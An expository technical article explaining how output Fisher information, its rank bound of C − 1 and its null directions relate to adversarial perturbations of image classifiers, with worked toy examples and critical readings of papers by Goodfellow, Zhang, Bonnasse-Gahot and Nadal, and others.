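# Fisher Information, Null Directions and Adversarial Vulnerability in Neural Networks

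## What adversarial perturbations, Fisher information and rank are

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A slight change to the pixels usually changes the probabilities slightly, but how much depends heavily on the pattern of the change. A few patterns change the probabilities sharply, while most have no effect as long as the change is very small. Fisher information, which statisticians use to measure how much can be learned from data about an unknown quantity, gives an exact way to distinguish the two kinds of pattern. An attacker can use a small change to make a good classifier give an absurd answer, and researchers disagree about what the scarcity of sensitive patterns means for such attacks.

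### Small changes that fool a network

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to change the network's answer but not a person's. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and shifted each pixel value by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The added pattern is too faint for a person to see, but it changed GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey that reprints the picture.

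To find the pattern, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed how the network's training loss L (its penalty for a wrong answer) responds to each pixel, and kept only the signs:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack changes every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε. The whole pattern of changes is one *direction* in the space of images. A direction specifies how to change all the pixels together, and only rarely does it change just one.

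The *budget*, also written ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed, and its meaning depends on how one measures size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark, uses 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in Euclidean length for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in the maximum norm for the larger ImageNet photographs. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and changing every one by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Euclidean length is the natural measure to use with Fisher matrices, so budgets without a label are Euclidean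 from here on.

Croce and colleagues count a perturbation as successful if it stays within the budget and the network's top class for the altered image differs from the true label. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size (the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer), so researchers run attacks and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound because an attack may be too weak to find a perturbation that works, and some defences do little more than flatten the gradients that attacks follow.

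To keep the bound tight, the benchmark runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each tried on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two take repeated small steps along the gradient, using different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses the network's outputs without gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses AutoAttack and the 8/255 budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks trained for robustness with ordinary ones. Its robust CIFAR-10 models keep 27–64% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. On unaltered images they score 82–94%, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary reference model.

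Two other measures appear often in work on Fisher information. The *fooling rate* is the share of images on which an attack changes the answer. The *smallest fooling perturbation* is the shortest perturbation that changes the answer on a given image, and its advantage is that it doesn't depend on a chosen budget. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, searched for it with a one-step gradient attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they found average lengths of 2.11 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the smallest even though ImageNet images have by far the most pixels over which to spread the change.

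### From scores to the Fisher matrix

A classifier's last layer computes one score per class. These scores are the *logits*, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The *Jacobian*, J, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per logit and one column per pixel value. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by roughly Jδ.

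Measuring how far the probabilities have moved takes a notion of distance between distributions, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

The KL divergence from p to q is zero only when p and q are equal. It is not symmetric, which is why people avoid calling it a distance. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51.

The *output Fisher matrix*, F(x), describes how the probabilities respond to every possible small change at once. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, set out the definition most plainly. For each class c, take the gradient g_c of log p(c|x) with respect to the input x, a vector with one entry per pixel value. Multiply it by its own transpose, which gives a square table with a row and a column for every pixel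 value. Then average these tables over the classes, weighting each by the probability that the network gives to that class:

F(x) = Σ_c p(c|x) g_c g_cᵀ

The sensitivity along a unit vector v is vᵀF(x)v. This equals Σ_c p(c|x)(g_c · v)², the average squared slope of the log-probabilities along v. It is never negative, and it is zero only when no class probability has any slope in that direction. For a small step δ, ½δᵀF(x)δ approximates the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the step.

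The average is over the network's own predictions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* that it is not over random weights or random inputs. It also doesn't use the true label. F(x) therefore measures how much the predictions change, not whether they become more or less accurate, so a step that corrects a wrong answer can count exactly as much as one that makes a right answer wrong. F(x) also gives δ and −δ the same value, though one may raise the network's confidence in the correct class and the other lower it. For this reason, the attack by Zhao and colleagues flips the sign of the perturbation if the loss has not gone up.

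### Eigenvectors, rank and null directions

A toy network with two inputs and two classes illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose the difference between its logits is s = 4x₁ + 2x₂. Sengupta and Anastasio show that with two classes, the Fisher matrix reduces to p₁p₂(∇s)(∇s)ᵀ, where ∇s is the gradient of s as a column vector. Where both classes have probability one half, the matrix's rows are (4, 2) and (2, 1).

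Multiplying this matrix by the vector (2, 1) gives (10, 5), which is the same vector stretched to five times its length. A vector that a matrix only stretches is an *eigenvector*, and the stretching factor is its *eigenvalue*. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −2), which is at right angles to the first vector, gives (0, 0), so (1, −2) is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue zero. The first eigenvector is the matrix's *sensitive direction* and the second is its *null direction*. A step of length 0.1 along the sensitive direction raises the first class's probability from 0.50 to 0.61, while a step along the null direction leaves it at 0.50.

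The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it is not zero, here one. The matrix is *rank-deficient* because its rank is less than its size, two, and its null directions together form its *null space*. The *largest eigenvalue*, here five, is the sensitivity along the worst direction. It can change while the rank stays the same. At a point where the toy network gives one class a probability of 0.99, the factor p₁p₂ falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 and the largest eigenvalue falls from 5 to about 0.2, but the rank is still one and the null direction is the same.

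For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns and, with ten classes, a rank of at most nine, so at least 3,063 independent directions are null. Some of the remaining directions may have eigenvalues so small that calling them sensitive would be misleading, so researchers also use an *effective rank*, which counts only the directions whose eigenvalues are not negligible. The cutoff is a choice. Sengupta and Anastasio, for instance, keep the fewest leading eigenvectors whose eigenvalues add up to a set share of the total.

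The toy network's *level sets*, the sets of inputs with exactly the same output, are straight lines, so a step of any length along the null direction leaves the output unchanged. Real networks don't have straight level sets. For them, F(x) describes the network only near the input x, and a different image has a different matrix with its own null space.

### Four matrices with one name

Any Fisher information matrix depends on the choice of a probability distribution and of a variable whose small changes shift that distribution. Four combinations matter for adversarial vulnerability, and papers call nearly all of them simply "the Fisher information".

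| Matrix | Which probabilities | What changes | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output Fisher matrix | The network's class probabilities | The input | The network's answer near one input |
| Representation Fisher matrix | The activities of a slightly noisy hidden layer | The input, or features underlying it | One layer of the network |
| Class Fisher matrix | The true class probabilities | The input, or features underlying it | The task |
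| Parameter Fisher matrix | The network's class probabilities | The weights and biases | The fit between weights and data |

"Fisher matrix" without qualification will mean the output Fisher matrix. The representation matrix, F_code, and the class matrix, F_cat, come from Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025). A *representation* is the set of activities of a hidden layer in response to an input, from which later layers compute the output. It has a Fisher matrix only if it is noisy, because a layer that always responds identically to the same input has no spread of responses to compare. With independent Gaussian noise of strength σ on every unit, the matrix is JᵀJ/σ², where J is now the layer's Jacobian. Halving the assumed noise makes every eigenvalue four times larger but doesn't change the rank. As in classical statistics, the inverse of this matrix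 is a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimate of the features from the noisy activities.

The class Fisher matrix depends on the true class probabilities, not on any trained network. It measures how quickly those probabilities change as the input changes, so it tends to be large near the boundary between two classes (a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9) and small well inside one. If a network learned the true probabilities perfectly, its output Fisher matrix would equal the class Fisher matrix. Real networks do not, so a statement about one matrix does not necessarily hold for the other. Nor does a statement about the representation matrix necessarily hold for the output matrix, because a change in the input may alter a hidden layer without changing the output if the later layers are insensitive to the difference.

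The parameter Fisher matrix causes the most confusion, because much of the writing on "the Fisher information of a network" concerns this one, including some on adversarial attacks. In *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, Martin and Elster (2019) use it to detect tampered inputs. They expect an input that fits badly with what the network has learned to produce a large Fisher matrix over the weights and biases. Even a fairly small network has around a million weights and biases, too many to compute the full matrix, so they compute summaries of its size, such as the sum of its diagonal entries, and flag an image when the summary passes a threshold.

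This works moderately well. Martin and Elster report the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.92–0.94 on MNIST, 0.82–0.86 on Fruits-360 (photographs of fruit in 116 classes) and only 0.77–0.79 on CIFAR-10, where the attack had cut the network's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2%. These figures don't show whether input directions are null, because the derivatives are with respect to the weights. Martin and Elster state that other researchers treat the input as the variable and that they do not. Later papers are less careful. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list Martin and Elster's work beside research on the input matrix, as an example of robust training, without noting the difference.

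*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also uses Fisher information over the weights, and the rank in its title is that of the weight updates in a fine-tuning method. It is therefore less close to this subject than its combination of "rank", "robustness" and Fisher information suggests. The quickest way to tell which Fisher information a paper uses is to check the subscript on the gradient, since ∇ₓ is taken over the input and ∇_θ over the weights.

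### What low rank might mean for an attacker

A model can be vulnerable to attack even when only one input direction affects its output. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear two-class model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its Fisher matrix has rank one, so 783 of the 784 directions in an MNIST image are null. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under their attack, which used a maximum-norm budget of .25 that still leaves the digits easy for a person to read. The experiment does not settle whether low rank helps or hurts, because it included no comparable model of higher rank.

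One view is that low rank protects a network, since any part of a perturbation that falls in the null space has no effect and an attacker has few other directions to use. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues focus instead on the largest eigenvalue, on the grounds that an attacker needs only the single worst direction and its strength matters more than the number of other directions. A more pessimistic view is that low rank is a symptom of training having discarded most of the features that could identify a class, so the network's answer fails when someone alters the few it still uses. Other researchers locate the weakness in the null directions themselves, because an image can change so much along them that a person would give a different answer while the network still gives the old one.

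## Why a small step in a null direction leaves the output unchanged

All four views rest on the same short derivation, which relates a small step in the input to the resulting change in the class probabilities. It needs little more than the definition of the Fisher matrix and the fact that probabilities sum to one. Papers sometimes leave out its limits when they restate it.

### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

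Take an input x and a small step δ, and write p_c(x) for p(c|x). The KL divergence from the old class probabilities to the new ones is

KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ)) = Σ_c p_c(x) [ln p_c(x) − ln p_c(x+δ)]

Zhang and colleagues work through its expansion line by line. For each class, a Taylor series approximates the new log-probability by the old one plus a slope term and a curvature term:

ln p_c(x+δ) ≈ ln p_c(x) + g_c·δ + ½ δᵀH_cδ

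As before, g_c is the gradient of ln p_c. H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p_c. When we substitute the second-order expansion of ln p_c into the KL divergence, the old log-probabilities cancel. This leaves a weighted sum of slopes and a weighted sum of curvatures, both with a minus sign.

The slopes add up to nothing. The gradient g_c equals ∇p_c/p_c, so weighting it by p_c gives back ∇p_c, and the sum of the ∇p_c over all classes is the gradient of the number one. For the curvatures, differentiating ∇p_c/p_c once more gives H_c = ∇²p_c/p_c − g_c g_cᵀ. Weighted and summed, the first part vanishes for the same reason as the slopes, and the second part is −F(x). The two minus signs cancel:

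KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

The first-order term is missing because KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. The Fisher matrix describes the curvature at that minimum in each direction, and the null directions are those in which the curvature is zero.

In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) give the same expansion for what they call the "local data matrix", but without the factor ½ and with the two distributions swapped. Neither difference matters for null directions, because a constant factor doesn't change a zero value and the asymmetry of the KL divergence appears only beyond second order. More importantly, they say that the probabilities along a null direction are constant only up to a second-order approximation. In *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), including Fioresi, write without this qualification that the distribution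 does not change along such directions.

Along a null direction, the quadratic term in the expansion of the KL divergence is zero. The cubic term must be zero too, because it would change sign if the step were reversed, and the KL divergence cannot be negative. The first term that can be nonzero is fourth-order. Halving a very short step therefore cuts the KL divergence to a quarter along a sensitive direction and to a sixteenth or less along a null one. "Unchanged" is shorthand for this behavior, and a long step may still change the output.

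Zhang and colleagues measured what the quadratic formula leaves out on 500 CIFAR-10 images and four networks, using a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, a size attackers use. The remainder ranged from about 0.00003 to 0.0017, while the networks' largest eigenvalues ranged from 0.09 to 2.18, and they conclude that one can ignore the remainder. That conclusion is much less well supported for a null step than for a perturbation with a large sensitive part, because the remainder is a null step's entire effect. Their theoretical bound on the remainder doesn't help, because it grows with the number of pixel values to the power 3/2 and contains a bound on third derivatives that nobody knows for a real network.

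The derivation also assumes that the derivatives exist. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so they have no derivative at zero. Novelli and colleagues set the slope there to 1 and rely on an earlier proof that the inputs where the network has no derivative lie within a finite number of hyperplanes. These have zero volume, so an image almost never falls exactly on one. Between the hyperplanes, the logits of a ReLU network are exactly linear in the input, so a null step has no effect at all until it crosses a hyperplane.

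### What a null step does to the logits

The probabilities come from the logits, so it should be possible to say what a null step does to those. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives ln p_c = z_c − ln Σ_j exp(z_j), and differentiating gives

g_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

Each g_c is the gradient of one logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Zhang and colleagues insert this into the definition of the Fisher matrix and, after some algebra, obtain

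F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The rows of J are the logit gradients, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of class probabilities, and ppᵀ is the matrix with entries p_i p_j.

This looks forbidding but has a simple reading. Let u = Jδ be the list of changes that the step makes to the logits. Then

δᵀFδ = Σ_c p_c u_c² − (Σ_c p_c u_c)²

which is the variance of the logit changes, if one picks a class at random with the network's own probabilities. A variance is zero only when every value that can occur is the same. The softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so they all can occur. A step is null exactly when it changes every logit by the same amount.

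Adding the same amount a to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(a), and this factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. If only the first logit rises, from 2 to 2.1, the variance of the logit changes under the original probabilities is about 0.0022. Half of that is 0.0011, which matches the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities to two significant figures.

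Fδ = 0 exactly when a step δ changes no class probability to first order. If Fδ = 0, then δᵀFδ = Σ_c p_c (g_c·δ)² is also zero. Because the weights p_c are positive, every g_c·δ must be zero, and so must p_c g_c·δ, the first-order change in p_c. Conversely, if no probability changes to first order, every g_c·δ is zero, and so is Fδ = Σ_c p_c g_c (g_c·δ).

Novelli and colleagues point out that the null space of the middle matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ always consists of the multiples of the all-ones vector, whatever the probabilities are. The null directions at a given input therefore depend on the logit gradients and not on how confident the network is. This is why the two-input toy network kept its null direction as it grew more confident.

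### A classifier with three inputs

For example, suppose a two-class model has three inputs and a single score w·x, where w = (3, 4, 0). The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). At x = 0, both classes have probability one half, and the Fisher matrix is ¼wwᵀ, with rows (2.25, 3, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its only non-zero eigenvalue is ¼ × 25 = 6.25, with eigenvector w.

A step of length 0.1 along w is (0.06, 0.08, 0). It raises the score from 0 to 0.5 and the first class's probability from 0.50 to 0.62. The formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 6.25 × 0.01 = 0.03125, close to the exact value of 0.0309. The formula is inaccurate for a step ten times as long, giving 3.1 when the exact value is 1.8.

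Steps along (4, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both leave the output unchanged. The third input has no connection to the score, so changing it has no effect. The first two inputs have sensitivities of 2.25 and 4 when changed alone, but their effects cancel along (4, −3, 0) because 3 × 4 = 4 × 3. A null direction can therefore include pixels that matter individually. Most null directions in an image classifier are presumably of this kind, with thousands of such pixels changing in a pattern whose effects cancel. A map that scores pixels one at a time would not reveal these directions.

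Most steps combine a component along w with a component in a null direction. The step (0.30, −0.10, 0.50) has length 0.59, almost six times that of the step along w, but it also raises the score by exactly 0.5 because only its component along w, of length 0.1, has any effect. As in the toy network, the score is linear, so the null component's contributions to the score cancel for steps of any length.

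### Why the rank is below the number of classes

The Fisher matrix is a weighted sum of C rank-one matrices g_c g_cᵀ, one per class, so its rank cannot exceed C. Zhang and colleagues give this bound, which is correct but slightly loose. The identity Σ_c p_c g_c = 0, which made the slopes in the KL expansion cancel, also means that any C − 1 of the gradients determine the last. The gradients therefore span at most C − 1 dimensions, and any step perpendicular to that span is null. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal prove the C − 1 bound for the class Fisher matrix. Their argument uses only that the probabilities sum to one, so it also holds for a network's output.

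The looser figure comes from factoring the matrix through the C output probabilities instead of the logits, as Zhao and colleagues do. Their middle matrix has no null directions, so counting outputs suggests C. That count includes one direction too many, because softmax probabilities always sum to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

The literature is not quite consistent on the point. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) gives C − 1. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a rank strictly below C, which is the same thing, and adds that a matrix of such low rank cannot serve as a measure of distance on the whole input space, because different images can then be at distance zero. Grementieri and Fioresi prove the strict version but list the bound as 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With the direction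 removed, their input sizes give these figures:

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Classes | Highest possible rank | Fewest possible null directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 | 775 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 99 | 2,973 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 999 | 149,529 |

For ImageNet the correction is trivial. For a two-class model, it decides whether an attacker has one direction to work with or two.

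A second limit applies when the output depends on the input only through a few underlying features. Suppose there are m of them, such as the angle and the thickness of a pen stroke. A step that leaves all m features unchanged to first order also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sensitive directions must lie in the span of the m feature gradients. The two limits combine:

rank F ≤ min(C − 1, m)

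The features need not be recognisable to a person. They can be the units of a narrow hidden layer, so a 1,000-class network whose signal passes through a layer of 50 units has a rank of at most 50.

It is harder to tell whether a network reaches the bound. Grementieri and Fioresi suppose that an untrained network has rank C − 1 at almost every input, because its gradients point in random directions. Once training starts, they say, the rank is hard to compute numerically, because a tiny error can turn a zero eigenvalue into a non-zero one. They therefore tracked the *trace*, the sum of the eigenvalues, during training, and took a fall below its starting value as a sign that the rank had begun to vary from image to image. That inference is weak, because the trace of the two-input toy network also falls as the network becomes more confident, while its rank stays at one.

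Zhang and colleagues use the low rank to replace the full Fisher matrix with a C × C matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Its entries are √(p_i p_j) g_i·g_j. For an ImageNet classifier, this reduces the number of entries from about 23 billion to one million.

The bound does not depend on the network's weights, accuracy or training. The Fisher matrix of a CIFAR-10 classifier therefore has rank at most nine, whether the classifier fails under every attack or was trained to resist them. The ranks of two such networks can differ only if at least one is below nine. If both are nine, the difference in robustness must come from something else, such as the size of the eigenvalues, how many of them are negligible, or which pixel patterns the sensitive directions correspond to.

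### From a hidden layer to the output

Much of the theory concerns hidden layers, so its results need translating before they apply to the output. For a layer with additive noise, the representation Fisher matrix is

F_rep = J_rᵀ K J_r

J_r is the layer's Jacobian, and K is a matrix that depends only on the noise. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for Gaussian noise, where K is the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal extend the formula to noise with any smooth distribution, building K from the Fisher information of that distribution. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across units, K only multiplies the Fisher information matrix by a constant. Correlated noise also changes the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

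An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so computing its Fisher information requires an assumption about noise. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, assume equal, independent Gaussian noise on every unit, and Feather and colleagues do the same. The overall size of the eigenvalues is then arbitrary, so Feather and colleagues compare networks with a measure that depends only on the relative sensitivity of different directions. The null space is the same for any choice of ordinary Gaussian noise. So long as K has no null directions of its own, F_rep v = 0 exactly when J_r v = 0, which means that a small step along v does not change the layer's activities to first order.

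If a small step v leaves this layer's activities unchanged to first order, it leaves the logits unchanged to first order too. By the chain rule, the first-order change in the logits is LJ_rv, where L is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the layer's activities, so it is zero whenever J_rv is zero. The converse does not hold, because L usually has null directions of its own, and LJ_rv can therefore be zero when J_rv is not.

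The network that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained on MNIST has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and ten classes. At most 256 independent input directions can affect the last hidden layer, so at least 528 are null for the representation. At least 775 are null for the output. If both ranks are at their maximum, 247 independent directions change the representation but not the class probabilities. The number of independent input directions that affect a hidden layer is therefore only an upper limit on the number that affect the output, and it can be much larger.

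The same rule holds when the layers really are noisy, although the chain rule no longer proves it. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) states it as a data-processing inequality for Fisher information: if the input influences the later layer only through the earlier one, the later layer has no more Fisher information about the input than the earlier one does. *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities* (2007) describes such a theorem for the Fisher matrix. In matrix form, for any direction v, vᵀFv is no larger for the later layer than for the earlier one. If the earlier value is zero, the later one must be zero too, since neither can be negative.

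Fisher information is the mean square of the *score*, the slope of the log-probability of the observed activities. The later layer's score is the average of the earlier layer's scores over all the earlier activities that could have produced the later layer's activities. Averaging never raises a mean square, so the later layer cannot have more Fisher information than the earlier one. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also use a data-processing inequality, but theirs shows that later layers cannot gain mutual information with the true class, which on its own implies nothing about individual null directions.

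Both arguments require that everything the output depends on passes through the layer. A single layer bypassed by a skip connection, which carries earlier activities past some layers and adds them back later, doesn't meet this requirement. A small step in a direction that is null for that layer can still change the output through the skip connection. In such networks, the arguments apply only to all the activities at a given depth taken together, including those carried by skip connections.

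An experiment that Berardino and colleagues ran for another purpose gives some evidence of how insensitivity builds up with depth in a real network. They computed the image distortions to which each of six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, was most and least sensitive. They then measured how strong each distortion had to be before a person could detect it, using ten people and six photographs. In general, the deeper the layer, the more easily people saw the distortions to which it was least sensitive. Only the deepest of the six layers has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so it must have exact null directions. Berardino and colleagues suggest that this might explain the result, or that training might have taught the network to ignore too much. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

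### The source of the claim about attacks

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal make the connection to adversarial attacks in Appendix F of their paper, which is otherwise about how learning to sort inputs into categories shapes hidden layers. The main text works in a small space of features and assumes that the representation Fisher matrix there has no null directions, because the theory requires its inverse. The appendix carries the results back to the input. In its notation, s is the input, x the list of features, and J the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input:

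F(s) = JᵀF(x)J

The derivation applies the chain rule twice. The second derivatives of the features appear in an extra term, which vanishes because the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds for both the class matrix F_cat and the representation matrix F_code.

They then state that F(s) and F(x) have equal rank. This assumes, though they don't say so, that J has full row rank, meaning that small input changes can move the features in every combination. For example, with two inputs and the features x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂², the second feature has zero slope at s₂ = 0, so it doesn't respond to first order. F(x) may have rank two there, but F(s) has rank at most one. The rank of F(s) is never greater than that of F(x), and the claim about attacks needs only this. Counting a network's features from the rank of its Fisher matrix would require equal ranks.

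With a single feature, J has one row, the gradient of that feature. F(s) then has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the feature's own Fisher information times the squared length of the gradient, and every direction perpendicular to the gradient is null. If the feature responds twice as steeply to the pixels, the eigenvalue quadruples but the rank stays at one, so a low rank does not limit sensitivity.

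The appendix then relates the null space to the Cramér-Rao bound, the lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the variance of any unbiased estimate of the input is at least 1/λ, so the standard error is at least 0.1 when λ is 100 and at least 10 when λ is 0.01. When λ is zero, the bound is undefined because the hidden activities contain no local information about that component of the input. An observer who sees only these activities can reconstruct the components along the sensitive directions, with precision limited by the bound, but cannot recover the components along null directions in this way.

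Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal infer in one sentence that an adversarial perturbation can affect the output only through its components outside the null directions, since only those change the activities. The mathematics above supports this for very small steps, a restriction they don't repeat there. In the three-input example, the mixed step's effect came entirely from a component of length 0.1. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal don't attack a network or measure robustness. Their experiments on handwritten digits concern sensitivity along paths between pairs of digits, such as a 4 and a 9.

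The sentence also gives only a necessary condition. A perturbation may change the components that affect the hidden layer without changing the output, if the later layers discard the difference. The condition also doesn't indicate how easily an attacker can succeed, since one remaining component with a huge eigenvalue satisfies it as well as nine with tiny ones.

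## Why training leaves a network with few sensitive directions

A classifier's output has at most C − 1 sensitive directions, whether or not it has been trained. This limit doesn't explain why a hidden layer, which can respond to many more directions, should lose most of them too. The theory of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal gives a reason, starting from the ordinary training loss.

### Cross-entropy and information about the class

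Most classifiers learn by reducing the *cross-entropy* loss. For one image it is −ln g_y, where g_y is the probability that the network gives to the image's true class y. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal split the average loss over all possible images into three parts:

average loss = H(Y|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)] + D

Y is the class, S is the input image and R is the noisy activities of the last hidden layer. H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the class that remains when the whole image is known, and no network can change it. I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The bracket is therefore the information about the class that the network loses between the image and the last hidden layer. D is the average KL divergence from the best class probabilities computable from the activities to those the output layer gives.

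Neither the bracket nor D can be negative. The bracket depends only on the earlier layers, so the output layer affects only D. So if the output layer can compute those best probabilities, a network with the lowest possible loss has hidden layers that carry as much information about the class as they can.

This result describes the minimum of the loss. During training, the loss can also fall because D falls, with no change in the information the hidden layer carries. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal acknowledge that the derivation averages over the full distribution of images, whereas a real network learns from a finite sample.

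### Where a wide layer should be sensitive

The next step assumes that the hidden activities depend on the input only through a short list of features, x, plus some noise. When the layer has many more units than there are features, it carries nearly all the class information in the features, I(Y;X). The shortfall is

I(Y;X) − I(Y;R) ≈ ½ ⟨tr(F_cat F_code⁻¹)⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over the feature values in the data, and tr is the trace. F_cat is the class Fisher matrix and F_code is the representation Fisher matrix, both with respect to the features. F_code normally grows in proportion to the number of units, so doubling the layer's width halves the shortfall.

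With a single feature, the trace is the ratio F_cat/F_code, which a rough argument can explain. By the Cramér-Rao bound, estimating the feature from the noisy activities gives an error variance of about 1/F_code. An error of δ in the feature shifts the class probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½F_cat δ². Replacing δ² with its average, 1/F_code, gives an average divergence of about ½F_cat/F_code. An imprecise feature therefore causes little divergence where the class probabilities change slowly with the feature, and a lot where they change quickly.

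Suppose that images cluster equally often around two values of the feature. F_cat is 9 at the first value, which is close to a class boundary, and 1 at the second. Suppose also that the layer's F_code at the two values must add up to 40. An equal split, 20 and 20, gives a shortfall of 0.125 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Moving sensitivity toward the boundary, with a split of 30 and 10, lowers the shortfall to 0.1 nats. Splitting in exact proportion to F_cat, 36 and 4, raises it back to 0.125 nats.

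The example needed a fixed total because the formula sets no limit on F_code: more sensitivity always helps. Any prediction about where the layer will be sensitive therefore depends on what limits it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal represent the limit by a price Ψ, an increasing function of F_code, and minimize

½⟨F_cat/F_code⟩ + λ⟨Ψ(F_code)⟩

where λ sets the weight of the price. At each value of the feature, they set the derivative with respect to F_code to zero, which gives

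F_code² Ψ′(F_code) = F_cat/(2λ)

If the penalty Ψ is F_code itself, then Ψ′ = 1 and the best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat, which is why the split of 30 to 10 did best. If the penalty is F_code raised to a positive power α, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat raised to the power 1/(1+α), so it increases with F_cat for every such α.

Exact proportionality comes from the *information bottleneck*, a principle due to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek. It favours a representation that carries as little information as possible about the input while keeping the information about the class. In a wide layer, the information about the feature is ½⟨ln F_code⟩ plus a constant, so the price is logarithmic. At each feature value, the quantity to minimize is

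½ ln F_code + ½β F_cat/F_code

where β is the weight on class information. Its derivative is zero when F_code = βF_cat, and the same equation holds for matrices when there are several features.

Ordinary training imposes none of these penalties explicitly. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest that limits on the weights could act like one, but they don't derive Ψ for any real training method. The argument also depends on noise. F_code is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ cuts the shortfall to a quarter. In a layer without noise, the shortfall disappears, and so does the reason for the two matrices to match. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compare their noise to dropout, a common training technique that randomly disturbs the activities of units. The argument is much weaker for a network trained without dropout or similar noise.

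### From matching matrices to lost directions

F_cat has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. If F_code is proportional to F_cat, the two have the same null directions, so a layer that starts out responding to more than C − 1 independent combinations of features should end up responding to at most C − 1.

But the formula contains F_code⁻¹, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal restrict it to features for which F_code has no null directions. They nevertheless expect successful learning to produce eigenvalues that are zero or very small.

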